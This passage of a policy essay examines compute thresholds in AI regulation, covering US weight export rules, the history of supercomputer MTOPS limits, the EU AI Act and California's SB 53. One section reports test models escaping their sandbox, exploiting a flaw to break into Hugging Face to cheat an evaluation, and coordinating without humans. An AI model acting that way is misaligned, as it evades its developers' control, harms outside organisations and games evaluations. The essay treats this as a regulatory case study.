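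The select agent rules don't cover naturally occurring anthrax in soil until someone collects it. Regulators can't control every field, so they concentrate on samples in laboratories. The US government's export rules for model weights made a similar exception for weights that were already public.

### The American export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the goods that can require an export licence. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule didn't control open-weight models, or any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if it had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

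The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, so its scope adjusted automatically as open-weight models improved. There is little point in guarding a file when a better one is available for free. Open-weight models were three to seven months behind, so each closed model would have dropped out of the control within months of a better one replacing it at the frontier, or sooner if progress slowed. The rule could have delayed the spread of a capability but not prevented it.

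Because published weights were exempt, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them on the internet for everyone.

The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with American chips, even after fine-tuning or compression. Similarly, under American nuclear cooperation agreements, plutonium that a foreign reactor produces from American fuel remains subject to American conditions. Inspectors can find and weigh that plutonium, but a customs officer cannot see a file crossing a border. In its guidance to cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that weights trained for a foreign customer could easily end up abroad "due to their digital nature", and told the companies to ask such customers whether they planned to export the model.

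The control was never tested in practice. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original rule was therefore still legally in effect, and companies had to decide how far to comply with it. Morrison Foerster reports that the department formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026.

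The government did not replace the control on weights, and its November rule on remote access covers chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule as a way to limit computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so the bureau is relying on the fact that copied weights need chips to run.

The remote-access rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A Chinese company could rent just under that many and, at ten copies per chip, run about 7,600 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The rule wouldn't apply if the company downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on Chinese-made chips in China.

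## Whether a compute threshold can be kept up to date

The United States has already tried to regulate computing with a threshold that quickly went out of date. For decades it restricted exports of the fastest computers because governments use them to design nuclear weapons and break codes. From the early 1990s, the rules rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this rating from the number and design of the processors, and needed a licence if it exceeded a limit that depended on the buyer's country.

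### Export limits on fast computers

In 1991, a computer counted as a supercomputer if it reached 195 MTOPS. Officials raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, and in January 1996 they set separate limits for four groups of countries. Most of the arguments were about the third group, which contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000.

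The 7,000 figure was based partly on a forecast. A 1995 Stanford University study for the government had predicted that machines of that speed would soon be too common to control. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, found that the study had no empirical evidence for this prediction.

Exporters also had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in November 1997 with a law that made exporters notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, even to a civilian buyer. The President could raise this level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report that justified the change.

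| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Wait before the new notice level applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 60 days |

The licence limit rose 27-fold between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. But it stayed at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, and then officials announced five increases in 30 months.

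Because of the 180-day wait, the notice level was still 2,000 MTOPS when Apple's Power Mac G4 went on sale in the autumn of 1999. The desktop computer exceeded that level, and Apple made a television advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks. The level did not rise to 6,500 until late January 2000, about a week before the President announced the next increase. Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October.

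In later reviews, the auditors criticised the measure and the reasoning behind it more than the delay. In December 2000 they called the system ineffective, because a country could link many unrestricted computers to match the performance of a restricted one. They also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002 they criticised the government for justifying a threshold of 190,000 MTOPS by the wide availability of such machines, without considering that countries such as China would now be able to buy computers they had struggled to build. Officials were therefore updating the threshold faster, but their justifications for changing it had not improved much.

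In April 2006, the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, which counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It gives vector processors, which work on long lists of numbers at once, three times the weight of ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 2.5 trillion FLOP/s from ordinary processors. After 15 years, officials had to change the unit as well as the limit. Jakub Pachocki's proposal to limit pre-training loss instead of compute would also change what is measured.

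The computer limits show that a government can revise a technical threshold several times in a few years. Training thresholds are harder to keep up to date. An exporter could read a machine's speed from its specifications, but training compute is a total that depends on how long the chips run and which operations count.

The other reason is the direction of the changes. Officials raised the export limit because fast computers had spread and controlling them had become pointless. Every increase freed companies from paperwork, so the computer industry lobbied for it. If a training threshold has to fall as methods improve, every change will put new duties on companies that had none, and those companies will lobby against it. Delays in raising the export limit lost American companies some sales, while delays in lowering a training threshold would leave some dangerous models unexamined.

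### Whether the number should rise or fall

In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick expects pressure to raise training thresholds, so it isn't obvious that they should fall. As computing improves and investment continues, more models will cross a fixed threshold, and the law will cover developers the legislature never had in mind. Orrick calls this "scope creep" and treats California's yearly review as the remedy.

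Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP is the right figure in January 2027. If the threshold is meant to cover only the leading developers, it should rise with the size of the largest training runs. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, it should be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by January 2029. If it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall with the compute needed for that ability. By the same date, it should be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP if that compute halves every eight months, or 10^24 FLOP if it falls tenfold each year.

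After two years, the thresholds needed for the two purposes differ by a factor of between 128 and 1,600. Updating the threshold faster wouldn't resolve this difference, because officials would first have to decide which purpose it should serve. The export rules had the same purpose throughout, which was to restrict machines that foreign buyers couldn't easily get elsewhere.

California's legislators mostly chose to have their law follow the leading AI developers. In the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they say they want to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also concede that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. On this view, the law deliberately excludes a cheap but dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations,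 at least for now.

### The updating clauses

The EU has the quickest procedure. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

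A six-month wait is about as long as the one Congress imposed on computer exports in 1997. In six months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 if it halves every eight months, or 3.2 if it falls tenfold each year. That error is tolerable for a rule that only selects models for closer study. But by December 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission had not changed the threshold, although experts and governments had been asking it to. The Act doesn't require the Commission to choose between tracking the frontier and tracking a fixed level of danger. The phrase "state of the art" suggests the first, while better algorithms are a reason to do the second.

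California's procedure is slower. Starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a bill to make them. If the first report led to an ordinary bill in the 2027 session, the new figure would apply from January 2028. That would be 27 months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which is how long a tenfold fall takes on the eight-month estimate. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

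Earlier versions were more flexible. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027 and kept the old definition in force if the agency missed its deadline. In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, lists the removal of this power among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. The opponents had a reasonable point, since whoever sets the number decides which companies have legal duties, but in removing the power legislators gave up most of the law's ability to adapt.

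New York and Illinois wrote the same 10^26 threshold as California into their own statutes, so a change in California's would not change theirs. The current agreement among the three states has some value to companies. The Reason Foundation warns that five or ten more state definitions would make compliance increasingly difficult, and suggests that states keep to shared national and international standards. CSIS notes that seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up AI bills. If one state updated its threshold promptly but alone, it would make both problems worse.

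Nuclear law offers almost no help with updating thresholds because its own have hardly ever needed to change. The IAEA's 8 kg figure dates from the 1970s. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires the strictest security for 2 kg of plutonium or more, and that figure hasn't changed either. Governments amended other parts of the convention in 2005, but the amendment didn't take effect until 2016 because two-thirds of the member countries had to ratify it. A compute threshold in a treaty with that procedure would become useless long before governments could correct it.

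The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster method for technical changes. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days later. Governments first used this method to change the lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty came into force, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. They have never changed the one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol.

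### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They exploited a security flaw and were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

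OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the hack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase could easily be read to mean that the models were below 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish did blame reliance on that number when he disclosed the company's training compute in December.

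SB 53's text supports a different explanation. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises only four kinds:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm; such risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No reported harm on that scale |
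| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three kinds require actual harm, and nobody reported any injuries. The fourth does not, and it is the closest fit. But breaking out of a sandbox through a security flaw isn't clearly the same as deceiving the developer, and someone would also have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

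Developers must report incidents only if they involve their frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For smaller models, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one. If OpenAI's two models were below the threshold, OpenAI had a second reason not to report. But even if they had been trained with 10^28 operations, the hack would still have had to fit one of the four kinds of incident, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable.

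The restriction to actual harm was a late concession. The committee's analysis lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with the loss of the Attorney General's power. SB 1047 had the same threshold of 10^26 operations but a wider definition of an incident, which would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face hack met that test, but the absence of injuries alone would not have ruled it out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

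The proposals that followed the hack mostly dealt with incidents and testing. In August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones at large developers. It did not ask them to review the compute threshold.

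The officials' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. None of its main recommendations, as given in the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), changes the 10^26 figure. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and outside experts would test models at every stage of training and release. Developers would report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

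The compute threshold could still become the next gap in California's reporting rules. If the state widens the definition of an incident but keeps the threshold at 10^26, a developer whose model breaks into another company will have to report the break-in only if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. By McCandlish's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. McCandlish's general warning is therefore sound, though the Hugging Face hack is a poor example of it.

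The recommendation to set standards for "all AI companies" doesn't avoid the problem either. Thousands of businesses build products on other companies' models, and legislators presumably don't intend to have each of them tested. *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

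### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

In Washington, the argument has been about how high to set the threshold. In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post on X in which David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, attacked the bill. He said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

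Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited biological attacks, job losses and loss of human control in an appeal for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports that Sacks then objected to the fixed costs for smaller developers and put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold.

The best answer to that last point came four days later, when McCandlish disclosed that some of the models that had advanced the frontier that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sacks may be right that the very largest models use 10^27 FLOP, but a threshold near that figure would miss others that are nearly as capable, or more capable at particular tasks. Anthropic also recommends a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, so its proposal takes into account the size of the company as well as the size of the model.

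Sacks makes a stronger point with the word "eventually". A training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and it gets cheaper as chips improve, so an ordinary startup may be able to afford one in a few years. A threshold left at 10^25 FLOP will therefore cover more companies every year.

Sacks's point about fixed costs depends on what the law requires. A small developer can produce California's basic transparency report in an afternoon, but security is much more expensive. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI said that protecting its models during training and testing had required substantial engineering work and computing power, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, chief executive of another technology company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. If the federal bill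 required that level of security from everyone above 10^25, Sacks would be largely right about the burden.

### How far a falling threshold would reach

If Congress or California lowered the threshold as training became more efficient, the law would soon cover many more developers. The costs below extend Heim and Koessler's prices to smaller training runs, and the counts are those given earlier from Epoch AI, Scher and colleagues, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

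| Threshold | Chip rental for one run | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | 3 (May 2026) |
| 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | About 18 (May 2026) |
| 10^24 FLOP | $700,000 | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) |
| 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | Over 200 (older count) |

The last two counts are out of date, so the real numbers must be higher. If a threshold started at 10^26 in January 2027 and fell tenfold each year, it would reach 10^23 in January 2030. On the eight-month estimate, it would get there in late 2033. By then, a university department could cross it with a modest research grant.

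A law meant to cover a fixed danger has to apply to everyone who can create that danger. If a dangerous ability becomes cheap to produce, that includes small companies and students. Legislators can lighten the duties as the compute threshold falls, but they can't keep covering the same danger while regulating only a handful of rich companies.

A legislature could write automatic reductions into the law, so that the threshold halved every eight months without another vote. This would avoid the yearly lobbying, but the legislature would have to choose a rate. At Gundlach's low estimate of 1.6× a year, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 2.4 × 10^25 after three years. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year, it would fall to 10^23. Those results differ by a factor of more than 200. A schedule based on the wrong rate would either miss most of the models it was meant to cover or include hundreds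 of harmless ones.

Under SB 1047, the old threshold would have stayed in force if the agency missed its deadline. A safer law could instead lower the threshold by a modest amount every year unless the agency published reasons for keeping it. Companies that wanted to stay outside the law would then have to argue against lowering it.

### Revenue tests

A revenue test lets a legislature lower the compute threshold without putting heavy duties on startups. California added one to SB 53 for this purpose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version from the summer of 2025 that set the test at $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million. If California lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and kept the revenue test, a startup above the new threshold but with revenue below $500 million would only have to publish a short transparency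 report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A dollar threshold also goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation at 3% a year, $500 million takes about 23 years to lose half its value. A legislature can index a dollar amount to a published price level, as SB 1047 would have done every year, but nobody publishes a comparable index for algorithmic efficiency.

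SB 53 measures a company's size by its revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has nothing to sell counts as small. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, would address this by also using a company's market value, the capital it has raised for AI, its research spending and its number of AI staff. It includes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which a commission could adjust, and a separate requirement about what the systems can do.

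Like the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, these financial measures would miss a dangerous model from a small company. The legislature acknowledged this in its finding about smaller companies. A revenue test therefore protects startups but leaves that danger for another law to address.

### Capability tests

A test of what a model can do doesn't need adjusting when training becomes more efficient, because it measures the model's abilities regardless of how much compute was used to train it. OpenAI already uses a threshold based on such tests. In August 2026, it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The amount of compute played no part in that decision. But OpenAI itself chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided how to respond.

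SB 53 leaves those choices to the companies too. A large developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set any. The November recommendations would move part of this work to the state and to independent testers. California is only starting to build the system this would require. Under Newsom's order, officials have until 1 May 2027 to set out how organisations can apply to become approved verifiers.

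Capability tests also need updating, because researchers have to write harder ones as models improve and think of new dangers to test for. Revising a test is easier than changing a statutory number, since experts can do it without a vote in the legislature. Compute would still be useful as a first filter for deciding which models to test. Legislators could then set the compute threshold fairly low, and it would matter less if the number were a year or two out of date, provided that the state could order a test of a suspicious model below it. The European Commission has this power, but SB 53 does not give it to California.
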